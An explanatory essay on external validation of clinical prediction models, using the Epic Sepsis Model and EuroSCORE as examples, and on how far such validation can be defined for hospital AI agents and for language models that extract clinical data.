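# External validation of predictive models and of general-purpose AI agents: what carries over

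## What external validation tests, and how agents differ from predictive models

External validation means testing a finished predictive model on data from a place, population or period that its developers did not use to build it. The practice has its largest literature in medicine, where hospitals use predictive models to estimate, for instance, a patient's risk of dying after surgery. These models often perform worse on new patients than on the patients whose data the developers used, so a hospital that buys one wants to know how it performs on its own wards. Organisations now also run AI agents, which are language models that pursue a goal over several steps by calling tools and acting on the results. Agents need testing at least as much as medical risk models do. Whether the methods statisticians developed for those models also work for agents depends on what the methods measure.

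### How researchers score a predictive model

A predictive model turns a fixed set of inputs into one defined output, such as a risk score. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* (Riley, Archer and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that takes eight facts about a heart attack patient and returns the probability that the patient dies within 30 days. To score the model, researchers compare each prediction with a label, which is the recorded true outcome. Here the label is whether the patient had died by day 30, a fact nobody disputes.

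Discrimination is how well the model separates the people who have the outcome from those who don't. The usual measure is the AUC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The idea is simpler than the name. Pick at random one patient who died and one who survived. The AUC is the probability that the model gave the higher risk score $s$ to the one who died:

$$\text{AUC} = P(s_{\text{died}} > s_{\text{survived}})$$

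A value of 1 means the model ranks every such pair correctly, and 0.5 means it does no better than chance. The heart attack model scored 0.81 on 38,642 patients whose data were not used to build it. Riley and colleagues set no threshold for a good value, because 0.8 might count as high in one field and 0.6 in another where prediction is harder.

Calibration is whether the predicted risks match what happens. Among patients with a predicted risk of 10%, about one in ten should die. A model can rank patients well and still be poorly calibrated. Halving every risk predicted by a well-calibrated model would leave the AUC unchanged, because the patients would stay in the same order, but every prediction would be too low. The heart attack model was well calibrated for risks up to about 15% but overstated the risk above 20%. That may do little harm, since doctors would probably treat high-risk and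 very-high-risk patients the same way. Overstating risk does harm when a decision depends on a cut-off. If doctors suggest a biopsy whenever the predicted risk of high-grade prostate cancer reaches 10%, a model that overstates risk leads to many unnecessary biopsies.

What researchers learn from these measurements depends on the data they use. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, use the term internal validation for a test on the data the developers used, or on data from the same source. In one common method, the developers split their patients into five or ten groups, build the model on all but one group, test it on the group they left out, and repeat until they have tested on every group. This detects overfitting, where a model has learned chance patterns in its dataset. It can't reveal much about how well the model would work for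 patients who differ from those in the dataset.

External validation tests a predictive model on new data. It is temporal when the data come from a later period at the same or a similar place, and geographical when they come from other centres. Researchers use it to study transportability, the degree to which performance in one setting holds in another. The model must stay unchanged during the test, so testers apply it "as originally specified", in Riley and colleagues' words, and do not refit it to the new data.

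The conditions in which a predictive model is used can change after it is developed. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) argues that no test settles a model's validity for good, and gives the example of EuroSCORE, which predicts death in hospital after heart surgery. Researchers followed the model through 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland. In 2001, 4.1% of patients died and the model's average prediction was 5.6%. By 2011, deaths had fallen to 2.8% while the average prediction had risen to 7.6%. The AUC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 with no steady decline, so anyone who watched only the AUC would have missed the growing overestimate. The cause is called distribution shift, a difference between the data a model's developers had and the data it is used on.

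### The Epic Sepsis Model at Michigan Medicine

Sepsis is a severe inflammatory response to infection that damages the organs. About one in three patients who die in hospital has it, and early treatment makes survival more likely, so hospitals want to be warned of it early. Epic Systems, which sells the health record software that more than half of US hospitals use, supplies a warning model called the Epic Sepsis Model. Its first version is a logistic regression, which in effect computes a weighted sum of entries in the patient's record and converts it to a score from 0 to 100 several times an hour. Epic built it on data from 405,000 patient encounters (Jercich, *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*) at three health systems between 2013 and 2015 (Healthcare Innovation, *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*). Michigan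 Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, was not one of the three.

Epic's documents gave an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. In 2021, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at Michigan published what they described as the first independent validation of the model. They reviewed 38,455 adult hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019, identified which patients had developed sepsis, and compared that with the model's scores. They measured an AUC of 0.63, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. They also found that the model was poorly calibrated.

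An AUC does not tell a nurse how many alarms to expect. For that one needs a threshold, and Michigan Medicine had set its alerts to go off at a score of 6, inside the range of 5 to 8 that Epic suggested. The study's counts then fill a small table:

| Hospital stays | Sepsis | No sepsis | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| All | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

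The model flagged 843 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33%. It flagged 18% of all stays, and only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis. Over the study period, that averages about 22 newly flagged patients a day, fewer than three of them with sepsis. Staff who evaluated each patient only at the first alert would have had to evaluate eight patients to find one case. Staff who evaluated patients at every alert, looking for sepsis in the next four hours, would have needed 109 evaluations per case, according to Patient Safety Solutions' *EPIC Sepsis Prediction Tool Falls Short* (2021).

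The count that I would expect a hospital to care about most is a different one.

Of the 2,552 sepsis patients, 183 triggered an alert and had not received timely antibiotics. The model could have helped these patients, but there was only one for every 38 flagged stays, a ratio the hospital could not have calculated from the AUC.

The measured figure was far below Epic's partly because the two analyses defined sepsis and dated its onset differently. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh explains that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one that Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention apply. Singh did not call Epic's analysis wrong.

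A second Michigan study, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024), analyzed 77,582 hospital stays, varying only which of the model's scores it counted. With every score up to discharge, the AUC was 0.87. With only scores from before the patient met the sepsis criteria, it was 0.62. With only scores from before staff had ordered any antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or lactate tests (lactate is a blood marker of poor circulation), it was 0.47, slightly worse than chance. The model probably picks up clinicians' own suspicions from the orders they place. In the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), Jenna Wiens, the study's corresponding author, says the team suspects this.

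Epic objected to the 2021 study. The company said that the threshold of 6 suited a rapid response team that wants to flag as many possible cases as it can, and that a hospital should tune the threshold for each type of user. It added that the 183 patients might otherwise have gone unnoticed. The point about the threshold is fair for the alert counts, since a higher threshold would have meant fewer false alarms and more missed cases. It does not apply to the AUC, which does not depend on the choice of threshold.

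### An agent on the same ward

In an invented case, a nurse is caring for a patient who has a temperature of 38.6°C and has become confused two days after bowel surgery. The nurse types into a panel beside the patient's record, asking whether anyone has sent blood cultures and what should happen next.

The agent software, the code around the language model (often called a harness or scaffold), sends the model this question, the hospital's standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model requests the last day's vital signs, and the software runs the request and returns the result. The model makes a second request for lab orders, which show no cultures since the operation, and a third for the hospital's sepsis protocol. It then writes a short answer for the nurse and drafts an order for blood cultures and a lactate test. The draft order stays in a queue until a physician signs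 it. A run is everything from the question to the draft order.

A vendor trained the language model for general use and hosts it. The hospital controls the configuration: the prompts, tools, permissions, data sources and agent software around the model. Without the tool that reads lab orders, the same model could not answer the first half of the nurse's question. If the instructions forbade drafting orders, the run should end with advice only. A test of the hospital's agent therefore tests the model and configuration together, while a vendor's published score for the model covers only the model.

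A grader also has to decide whether the run went well. The grader may be a person, a program or another language model. Records show whether cultures had gone to the lab, but it takes judgement to decide whether the advice was sound and whether the draft left out something a careful doctor would have included.

### Five claimed differences

The two systems seem to differ in five ways. Each difference still needs to be tested, and the sepsis model's history gives some reason to doubt that any of them is absolute.

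| Claimed difference | Epic Sepsis Model | Hospital agent |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended inputs | A fixed list of entries from the record | Any question a nurse can type, plus free text in the record |
| No fixed label | Sepsis or no sepsis, by a written definition | Many acceptable answers, which a grader must judge |
| Vendor updates | A new version every few years | Changes to a hosted model, announced or not |
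| Multi-step action | A score, on which staff may act | A chain of tool calls that ends in a draft order |
| Configuration by prompt | An alert threshold | Written instructions, tools, permissions and software |

A predictive model takes a fixed list of inputs, so a tester can compare two hospitals input by input, although the same input may not mean the same thing everywhere. Van Calster and colleagues cite a study of 2,407 patients with ovarian tumours in which about 20% of the variation in whether patients were recorded as using hormonal therapy came from differences between the clinicians who asked. A fixed list also lets a developer specify when the model should not be used. For example, Epic advises hospitals using the second version of its sepsis model to disregard scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available. It is much harder to set such limits on the questions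 a nurse might ask an agent.

The label that a predictive model is tested against is less fixed than it looks, because people choose it and could choose differently. In the Michigan studies, the same model at the same hospital had an AUC of 0.87 or 0.47 depending on which scores the researchers counted. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) used yet another definition of sepsis in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They acknowledge that it agrees imperfectly with physicians' chart reviews and leaves out patients whom nobody treated. Still, once people have chosen a label, a computer can apply it in the same way to 38,455 stays, whereas the soundness of an agent's advice has to be judged afresh for every run.

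Vendors update predictive models too. Epic released the second version of its sepsis model in 2022, replacing the regression with an ensemble of decision trees. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems and found AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version. It still performed well when they counted only scores from before clinicians had recognised the sepsis. The 2021 result therefore no longer applies to a hospital that has switched. But those hospitals had a version number and a known date of change, and they could keep the old model running silently in the background for comparison. A hospital that rents a language model may have none of these, depending on the vendor.

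Agents act in multiple steps, but the sepsis model also produces more than one score per patient. At Michigan the median was 93 scores per encounter, and the second version's AUC there was 0.82 when Wong and colleagues evaluated each encounter as a whole but 0.72 when they evaluated each score separately over the full stay. The scores can also change what happens next. If an alert leads to treatment that prevents the event, the prediction then looks wrong, a difficulty that Van Calster and colleagues discuss. The sepsis scores have this effect through the staff who act on them, whereas an agent uses each result directly in its next step. If its first request retrieves the wrong patient's vital signs, the error can reach the draft order with no person in between.

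Agents seem at first to differ from predictive models most in configuration, though the difference has narrowed because Epic now tunes its model to each hospital. In *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*, Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) attribute this change to criticism of the model's local performance. In the four-system study, the threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get very poor results. But a threshold is a number from 0 to 100, and a researcher can compute the results at every threshold from one set of recorded scores, which is why the AUC doesn't depend on the threshold. Prompts don't lie on a scale, so someone has to run the hospital agent again to find out how a reworded instruction affects it.

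## Conceptual arguments: can external validation be defined for an agent?

A hospital can rerun its agent every time someone rewords an instruction, but it is less clear what the result would measure. For predictive models, statisticians have defined exactly what such a result measures, and writing out the definition shows which parts of it have no equivalent for an agent.

### What an external validation estimates

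Let $f$ be a finished predictive model, $x$ the inputs for one case and $y$ the label. A loss function $L$ gives a number for how bad it is to predict $f(x)$ when the truth is $y$. External validation estimates the average loss over cases from a new setting:

$$R = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_{\text{new}}}\big[L(f(x),y)\big]$$

Here $P_{\text{new}}$ is the distribution of cases in the new setting and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. *Transporting a prediction model for use in a new target population* (Steingrimsson, Gatsonis and Dahabreh, 2021) defines performance this way, with squared error as the loss. If a model predicts a 10% risk of death for a patient and the patient dies, the squared error is $(0.1-1)^2 = 0.81$. If the patient lives, it is 0.01. The AUC fits the same form if the average is taken over pairs of patients. When the loss is 1 for every pair the model ranks wrongly and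 0 for every pair it ranks correctly, the average loss is one minus the AUC.

$R$ is defined only for a specified model $f$, population of inputs, outcome $y$, loss $L$ and conditions of use, such as when the model runs and which of its scores count. The conditions of use are easy to forget because they have no symbol. Changing only these conditions moved the sepsis model's AUC at Michigan from 0.87 to 0.47.

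Changing the population alone can change $R$ a great deal. Suppose a model's squared error averages 0.02 among low-risk patients and 0.20 among high-risk patients. A community hospital where 90% of patients are low-risk would measure an average error of 0.038. A referral hospital with equal numbers of each would measure 0.11, almost three times as much, even though the model's average error within each risk group is the same at both hospitals. Steingrimsson and colleagues call a variable like risk group a "prediction error modifier".

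The referral hospital could have worked out the 0.11 without recording any deaths, by reweighting the community hospital's results to match its own patients. This works if every kind of patient at the referral hospital could also turn up at the community hospital, and if patients with the same inputs have the same risk of death at both. Steingrimsson, Robertson and Dahabreh (2023) point out in *Sensitivity analysis for studies transporting prediction models* that nobody can check the second condition without outcomes from the referral hospital. They suggest assuming violations of various sizes and seeing how much the estimate changes. That is a sensible fallback, but a hospital that can record its own outcomes should do so.

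### The same expression for an agent

For an agent, the average loss could look like this:

$$R = \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim P(z\mid m,c,t,e)}\big[L(g(z,t))\big]$$

The language model $m$ and the configuration $c$ together replace $f$. A task $t$ comes from a task distribution $T$. The environment $e$ includes the patient record, the systems behind the tools and the people who respond to the agent. A run $z$ replaces the single output, and a grader's verdict $g(z,t)$ replaces the comparison with a label. There are two averages because an agent may handle the same task differently from one attempt to the next.

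The run hides most of the difficulty. Broken into steps, its probability is

$$P(z\mid m,c,t,e)=\prod_{k}\pi_{m,c}(a_k\mid h_k)\;q_e(o_k\mid h_k,a_k)$$

where $h_k$ is everything that has happened before step $k$, $a_k$ is the agent's action and $o_k$ is what the environment returns. The factor $\pi$ describes the agent and the factor $q$ describes the environment. A predictive model's test cases exist before anyone runs the model. What an agent sees at its third step depends on what it did at the first two.

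A researcher can score ten sepsis models on one set of recorded hospital stays. But a recording of one agent's run can't be used to test another agent once the second agent acts differently, because the recording doesn't include how the environment would have responded. Testing the second agent therefore requires an environment that can respond to whatever it tries.

This is less demanding for the hospital agent than it sounds, because nearly all of its steps are lookups, and a frozen copy of the record from when the nurse typed the question can supply the results. The copy can also hold a queue for draft orders, but it can't reproduce the physician's decision to sign, change or ignore a draft.

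The configuration is easy to specify because it consists of text, code and settings that a hospital can store. It must include even limits that seem minor, such as how many tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) the agent may use. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) cites an analysis of cybersecurity tests in which performance kept rising with the logarithm of the number of tokens used, up to 50 million. For the purpose of $R$, an agent that a test cuts off early is therefore a different agent from one that is allowed to continue. The model $m$ is harder to specify because the hospital can hold it fixed only if the vendor offers a fixed version.

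The hospital can only partly specify the tasks the panel will face. Once the panel is in use, the hospital can sample the questions that nurses type. Before launch it has to guess them, and after launch nurses learn what the panel is good at and ask different things. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warns that tests of general-purpose AI support no reliable quantitative conclusions about risk without strong assumptions about how people will use it, and that such assumptions are hard to justify. The hospital still has to guess, but guessing what nurses on two surgical wards will ask is far easier than guessing what the whole public will ask a chatbot.

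Specification restores the grader less well than any other term. With $g$ in place of $y$, $R$ is an average of the grader's judgments, so it misses any kind of failure the grader overlooks. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) reports that a widely used evaluator can miss a serious one. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, makes a related argument about psychologists who give human questionnaires to language models. Lin argues that validity belongs to an interpretation of scores and not to the instrument, so a change of respondent changes what a score could mean. An exam that separates good nurses from weak ones might not do the same for agents. A written marking scheme will help graders agree with each other, but it can't establish that its criteria capture good care.

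### The argument that external validation is undefined

Sam Relins and Daniel Birks, who study policing at the University of Leeds, argue in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026) that open-ended prose poses a more basic problem than imperfect graders, because it comes with no definition of "wrong". People who build a narrow model may not know how often it will be wrong, but they settled what "wrong" means when they defined the task. A report can assemble correct facts through faulty reasoning, or leave out the fact that mattered, and "no single element need be wrong for the whole to mislead". Relins and Birks call this a different kind of problem from the narrow model's, which they describe as one of degree.

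In the notation above, $g$ has no agreed criterion. $T$ is also unspecified, because a general-purpose model will attempt any task that someone can put into words. An average of an unspecified loss over an unspecified population is undefined, so it cannot be estimated.

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion about models such as GPT-3. Khlaaf wrote that evaluating their safety had become "intractable" because nobody had defined the conditions under which they were supposed to work. Khlaaf compared this with aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements and have no procedure for a "generic" vehicle, and therefore proposed a separate risk assessment for each intended use.

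Relins and Birks argue against this way of avoiding the problem. They say the distinction between narrow and general AI must follow "the model, not the wrapper", so a product built on a general-purpose model counts as general however narrow its job appears. They argue this because every such product inherits the model's open-ended output, learned bias and fluent rationalisation.

This seems right as a warning about how such a product may fail. A model with one job can still produce a persuasive wrong answer. But it doesn't follow that $R$ is undefined. The question of whether staff sent a patient's blood cultures to the lab has a right answer, whatever kind of software looked it up. Relins and Birks also propose pausing police use of general-purpose AI until "domain-specific evaluation methodologies" and findings exist, which assumes that people can work out what success means within a domain.

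Their argument still applies wherever people haven't yet done that work, and sometimes where they think they have. Relins and Birks cite a study of programming tasks that were chosen because automated tests could check the results. In that study, code that passed the tests was often still unfit for use.

### The argument that a narrow enough specification defines it

Medical statisticians had a similar dispute before agents arrived. Sperrin, Riley and colleagues (2022) argued in *Targeted validation* that researchers often tested models on whatever dataset was convenient, and that such tests can mislead. One of their examples is T-MACS, a model that predicts heart attacks in emergency patients with chest pain. Its developers built it with data from one Manchester hospital and tested it at others in the city. The results are useful to a Manchester hospital but of limited value to one in London.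 A later test in Australia and New Zealand offers little evidence for British hospitals but would be very valuable to an Australian one.

Sperrin and colleagues conclude that nobody should call a model simply "valid", only "valid for" a stated population and setting. They therefore argue that a thorough internal validation may be sufficient if the development data came from the patient population in which a hospital will use the model and included enough patients.

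The same results can mean different things depending on where a model is intended to be used. Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2026) analysed data from 10,693 patients at five Dutch hospitals who had received a new aortic valve through a catheter, in *Rethinking external validation for the target population*. They built a model of 30-day mortality on data from four hospitals, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until each hospital had served as the test site. At four of the five, the model did worse than in internal validation, which people would normally read as a bad sign.

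They then reweighted the patients at each test hospital to resemble the patients used to build the model. At three of the four hospitals the gap shrank or disappeared, so it had come largely from a different mix of patients. At the other, Hospital 5, much of the gap persisted, which suggests a fault in the model or a real difference in how inputs relate to deaths.

Hospital 4 shows why the place of use matters. The model's errors there were reasonable for most patients but rose sharply for the tenth least like the development group. The four hospitals that supplied the development data can still use the model if something flags the occasional unusual patient. But these patients are part of the population Hospital 4 has to treat, so an assessment of the model there must fully include its errors on them.

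Benthall and Clark (2025), in *Validity Is What You Need*, apply the same reasoning to agents and question whether any amount of general performance by a large model could validate one organisation's agent. Small errors can compound over many steps, but their main argument is about who has which information. The vendor trained the model without access to the organisation's private context. The application's developers may not know how the vendor will change the model, or what those who depend on the application need. Those who rely on the agent can't be confident in it on the basis of the vendor's guarantees, because those guarantees are general.

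Benthall and Clark both work for Monitaur, an AI governance company that could benefit from a finding that every application needs its own validation. But their conclusion doesn't depend on trusting them. A vendor's benchmark score comes from running the model $m$ with somebody else's tasks, configuration, environment and grader, so it doesn't determine the hospital's values for those four. Benthall and Clark may, however, give the impression that a general score is weaker evidence than it is. A model that often misreads tables will probably misread lab results, and a hospital choosing between two models would be foolish to ignore that.

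Researchers working on other kinds of evaluation make similar demands. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that each study state the population, task, organisational context and AI implementation for which its findings should hold. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents*, complain that studies call agents "generalizable" based on very different tests. They want every such claim placed in a hierarchy, for example web tasks, then travel, then ticket booking. They imagine a guarantee that could be checked, such as that an agent completes bookings on at least 80% of airline websites without human help.

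A validation result for a narrowly specified agent soon goes out of date. If every edited prompt creates a new agent, the old result strictly applies to one the hospital no longer runs. Sperrin and colleagues face a milder form of this problem and allow for judgement. They call the difference between the tested setting and the intended one a "validation gap", and suggest estimating its size by comparing the two groups of patients. Patients can be compared on a list of variables, such as age and kidney function, but there is no such list for two versions of a prompt, and changing one word might matter more than adding a page.

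External validation requires an unchanged $f$, but the hospital agent can't run at another site unchanged, because its tools connect to one hospital's records and its instructions cite that hospital's protocol. One solution is to test the installation procedure instead. The claim then becomes that a hospital which follows the vendor's procedure gets an agent that performs at a certain level. This is a legitimate claim, but a tester would need many hospitals to check it, because each installation counts as one case.

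### The argument that validation never licensed general claims

Van Calster and colleagues argue that a model's performance must vary, because patients differ between places, staff and equipment measure things differently, and both patients and measurements change over the years. A single external validation is therefore "only a snapshot", and its result may hold for only one place and time.

In one of their examples, researchers tested a model for predicting death from COVID-19 on 24 cohorts from 16 countries. The pooled AUC was 0.77, but the 95% prediction interval, the range in which a new cohort's result would probably fall, ran from 0.63 to 0.87. Calibration varied much more. The prediction interval for the ratio of observed to predicted deaths ran from 0.23 to 1.89, so in a new cohort the model might predict more than four times as many deaths as occurred, or only about half as many.

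On this view, critics who object that testing an agent at one hospital proves nothing about how it will do at the next are asking for proof that predictive models never provided. They may expect it because of the word "validation", which Collins and colleagues call ill defined. Collins and colleagues also warn that people can mistake a validated model for one approved for clinical use.

This is a good answer to anyone who wants a universal guarantee, but it understates what the statisticians achieved. The interval from 0.63 to 0.87 is a useful general claim because it forecasts performance in an untested cohort and gives the uncertainty of that forecast. Researchers calculate it by treating the result in each setting as a draw from a distribution and estimating that distribution's centre and spread. Sperrin and colleagues note that a small spread across the tested hospitals gives some confidence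 about the untested ones.

Researchers could estimate such an interval for an agent too, but they would need to test the same agent, or the same installation procedure, at many sites, with graders who apply the same standard everywhere. Without those tests, a hospital considering an agent has only another site's result from one point in time and cannot tell how far its own result might differ.

### Differences of kind and of degree

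If the definition still applies to a specified agent, the five differences between agents and predictive models need re-examining. Multi-step action seems the most likely to be a difference of kind, because an agent changes the world in which people are testing it, although deployed predictions do this too. For example, when a navigation service forecasts light traffic on a road, drivers switch to it and the traffic builds up.

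Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, review the theory of such effects. Write $D(f)$ for the distribution of cases that results from deploying the model $f$, and $f_0$ for the model in use when the existing data came in. The average loss after deployment, which they call the performative risk, splits into two parts:

$$\text{Risk}(f,D(f)) = \text{Risk}(f,D(f_0)) + \big[\text{Risk}(f,D(f)) - \text{Risk}(f,D(f_0))\big]$$

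A test on existing records estimates the part before the brackets but cannot measure the part inside, which is the effect of deployment itself. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes this effect as a distribution shift in response to the model.

Suppose a model correctly gives each of 100 patients a 40% risk of dying, and doctors respond with a treatment that saves half of those who would have died. The hospital records 20 deaths. The model now seems to overstate the risk by a factor of two because doctors acted on its predictions.

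In the opposite and more troubling case, a model looks accurate because acting on its predictions harmed patients. For example, doctors might withhold an operation from patients with a high predicted risk, some of whom then die because they didn't have it. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) characterises a set of models that harm a group of patients in this way and still discriminate well after deployment. It also proves that a model which is well calibrated both before and after deployment did not change the distribution of the data and was therefore useless for decisions, possibly because nobody acted on it.

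Accuracy is still defined when people react to a forecast. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount a result from the 1950s by the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and by Herbert Simon. Suppose a published forecast $\hat{y}$ between 0 and 1 causes the outcome $r(\hat{y})$, also between 0 and 1. If $r$ is continuous, at least one forecast satisfies $r(\hat{y})=\hat{y}$, so a forecast can come true even though people react to it.

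Feedback is faster with an agent than with a predictive model because it happens within a single run. The difference is one of degree, since clinicians who treat a patient after a model's alert also change the data behind that patient's next score. But it is large enough to make old recordings much less useful for validating agents.

Predictive models already pose part of the problem of open-ended inputs. Van Calster and colleagues describe a neural network that detected hip fractures on X-rays with an AUC of 0.78. When researchers compared only patients with similar characteristics, the AUC fell to 0.67. When they also matched on hospital processes, such as the model of scanner, it fell to 0.52, barely better than chance. The network's inputs contained information that nobody had listed. But the network always answered the same question, while a nurse can ask the agent about anything. The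 hospital can remove this difference in kind by limiting the agent to certain questions, provided it also tests whether the limit holds.

Predictive models can lack a fixed label too. In another of Van Calster and colleagues' examples, seven expert radiologists labelled 100 chest X-rays for pneumonia, and all seven agreed on only 52. But their votes can be reused to test any later model on those X-rays, while an agent's advice needs a new judgement on every run. I can see no specification that removes this difference for free text, though it disappears for questions with a single checkable answer.

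Vendor updates undermine the definition of external validation only when nobody can keep the model from changing. If a vendor replaces the model halfway through a test, the average result combines the performance of two agents, and the hospital may not keep using either. A contract that guarantees a fixed version solves the problem until the contract ends.

Configuration is a matter of degree. Two hospitals using "the same" sepsis model already run slightly different systems, because each sets its own alert thresholds and connects its own data to the model's inputs. An input with the same name may come from a different manufacturer's test kit at each hospital.

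### Which claims about the hospital agent become testable

Applied to the agent that helped the nurse, the definition sorts the claims a hospital might want to make.

| Claim | What decides it | Where the hospital can test it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent correctly reports whether staff have sent blood cultures | The lab record | On frozen copies of past records |
| It drafts an order when the sepsis protocol calls for one | The protocol | On frozen copies of past records |
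| Its advice is sound | Physicians with a written marking scheme | On frozen copies, with new grading for every run |
| Patients get antibiotics sooner | Treatment times | In live use, with a comparison group |
| It is safe for clinical use | Nothing yet | Nowhere, until someone narrows the claim |

Fully specified, the claim about blood cultures might cover one fixed model version in one stored configuration, limited to ten tool calls, answering the questions about cultures that nurses on two surgical wards typed in February. The loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Suppose the hospital draws 300 of these questions at random, runs the agent once on each and finds no errors. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of finding no errors would be $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%. The hospital can therefore be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 1% for those wards, that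 month and that configuration.

The claim about draft orders shows why somebody has to choose the loss. Suppose two configurations are tested on the same 100 cases. Configuration A misses 2 necessary orders and drafts 10 unnecessary ones, while configuration B misses 1 and drafts 25. If an unnecessary order counts as a loss of 1 and a missed order as 10, A has the lower average loss per case, 0.30 against 0.35. If a missed order counts as 20, B has the lower average, 0.45 against 0.50. Further testing cannot settle which ratio is right, because that depends on how bad the hospital thinks a missed infection is compared with an unnecessary order.

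Frozen records can't show whether patients get antibiotics sooner, because that depends on what physicians do with the drafts. A busy physician might sign every draft without reading it, or sign none. Physicians at another hospital might behave differently, which is one reason proponents of recurring local validation want each site to run its own tests before use and at intervals afterwards.

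## Multi-hospital studies: language models on tasks with known answers

The claim about blood cultures is narrow and has a known answer, so a hospital can test it on its own records. To find out whether the result holds elsewhere, someone has to repeat the test at another hospital. Researchers have begun to do this with language models that read medical reports. Most of these models do a simpler job than the agent on the ward. They receive one document and return an answer, which researchers compare with a reference.

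Such tests are still uncommon. Shankar, Sundar and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of large language models for extracting clinical data from breast cancer*, reviewed nine studies of models that extract facts such as tumour grade from breast cancer pathology reports. Only one study used data from an outside institution. It tested a system built mainly for kidney reports on 53 breast reports. Another study pooled reports from four Calgary hospitals before dividing them into training and test sets, so no hospital was new to the model. *Using natural language processing to extract information from clinical text*, a review of systems that fill clinical registries, found no external validation in 11 of 15 studies.

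The breast cancer reviewers counted a test as external only if its data came from institutions absent from the training set. That is easy to check when a hospital trains its own model. But in five of the nine studies, researchers only gave instructions to a model that a vendor had already trained, and few vendors publish a full list of their training text. The 53 breast reports came from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public research collection, so they may have been in the model's training data.

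### A frozen model on another hospital's records

Deng, Dennstädt and colleagues (2026), in *Comorbidity Classification from Clinical Free-Text using Large Language Models*, came closest to the classical design. They fine-tuned Mistral-24B, training it further on examples, to decide whether a patient's record showed each of six conditions, including diabetes, hypertension and atrial fibrillation. Anyone can download the model's weights (the numbers set during training), so the team could keep them fixed.

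The first test used 250 German-language records from the sleep centre at Bern's university hospital. Two physicians labelled each record and a third settled their disagreements. For each condition, precision $P$ is the share of the model's positive answers that are correct, and recall $R$ is the share of true cases that it finds. The F1 score combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The model's macro-F1, the unweighted average of its F1 scores for the six conditions, was 0.92. The team then ran the model on 250 discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV, an American research database, without further training or prompt changes. Macro-F1 dropped to 0.88, mainly because recall fell.

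The model lost only four points in moving from German sleep medicine to English hospital summaries, but the source of the reference answers changed too. No physician annotated the American summaries for this test, so the team used billing codes instead. Suppose the codes list 100 patients with diabetes, and the summaries mention diabetes for only 90 of them. A model that read every summary perfectly would have a recall of 0.90. Such mismatches are common. *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction to prompt, model, and schema* (2026) compared the two sources for acute kidney injury in a pool of 6,500 cases. The codes alone identified 150 cases, and the language model's reading of the summaries alone identified 103. The American figure therefore combines the model's errors with disagreements between codes and text. Chance could also account for some of the gap, since each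 site had only 250 records. Deng and colleagues sensibly call the American test a stress test rather than a head-to-head comparison.

*Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the language model Qwen3 on finding mistakes in radiology reports, such as a fracture described on the right and diagnosed on the left. The reports came from two hospitals in Yunnan, China, both affiliated with Kunming Medical University. The same two senior radiologists labelled 95,582 reports from the first hospital and 44,839 from the second under one written protocol, so the label stayed the same. Only 4.6% of the first hospital's reports contained an error, so a program that flagged nothing would have been right 95.4% of the time. The study therefore used balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to reports with errors and reports without them,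 and the model scored 0.98 at the first hospital and 0.94 at the second.

The first figure probably overstates the model's performance slightly, because the team had picked Qwen3 from five models using 10,000 of the first hospital's reports. Still, this is about as clean a result as the classical method can produce. A third hospital in the same province would have good reason to expect a similar result, but a hospital in another country would have much less.

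Even with a stable label, a model may score lower at a second site because the cases there are harder. One way to check is to test another model that was trained at neither site. *Mapping Clinical Intent in Internet Hospitals* did this for the task of sorting patients' online questions into eight types. A classifier trained on one hospital's questions had an F1 score of 0.680 there and 0.582 on a national platform. The scores of two language models that had received no training for the task fell by about 20 points. These models could not have overfitted to the first hospital's questions, so the national platform's questions were probably harder to sort or fitted the eight types less well. The trained classifier's loss of 9.8 points may therefore be a poor measure of how well it generalizes to new sites.

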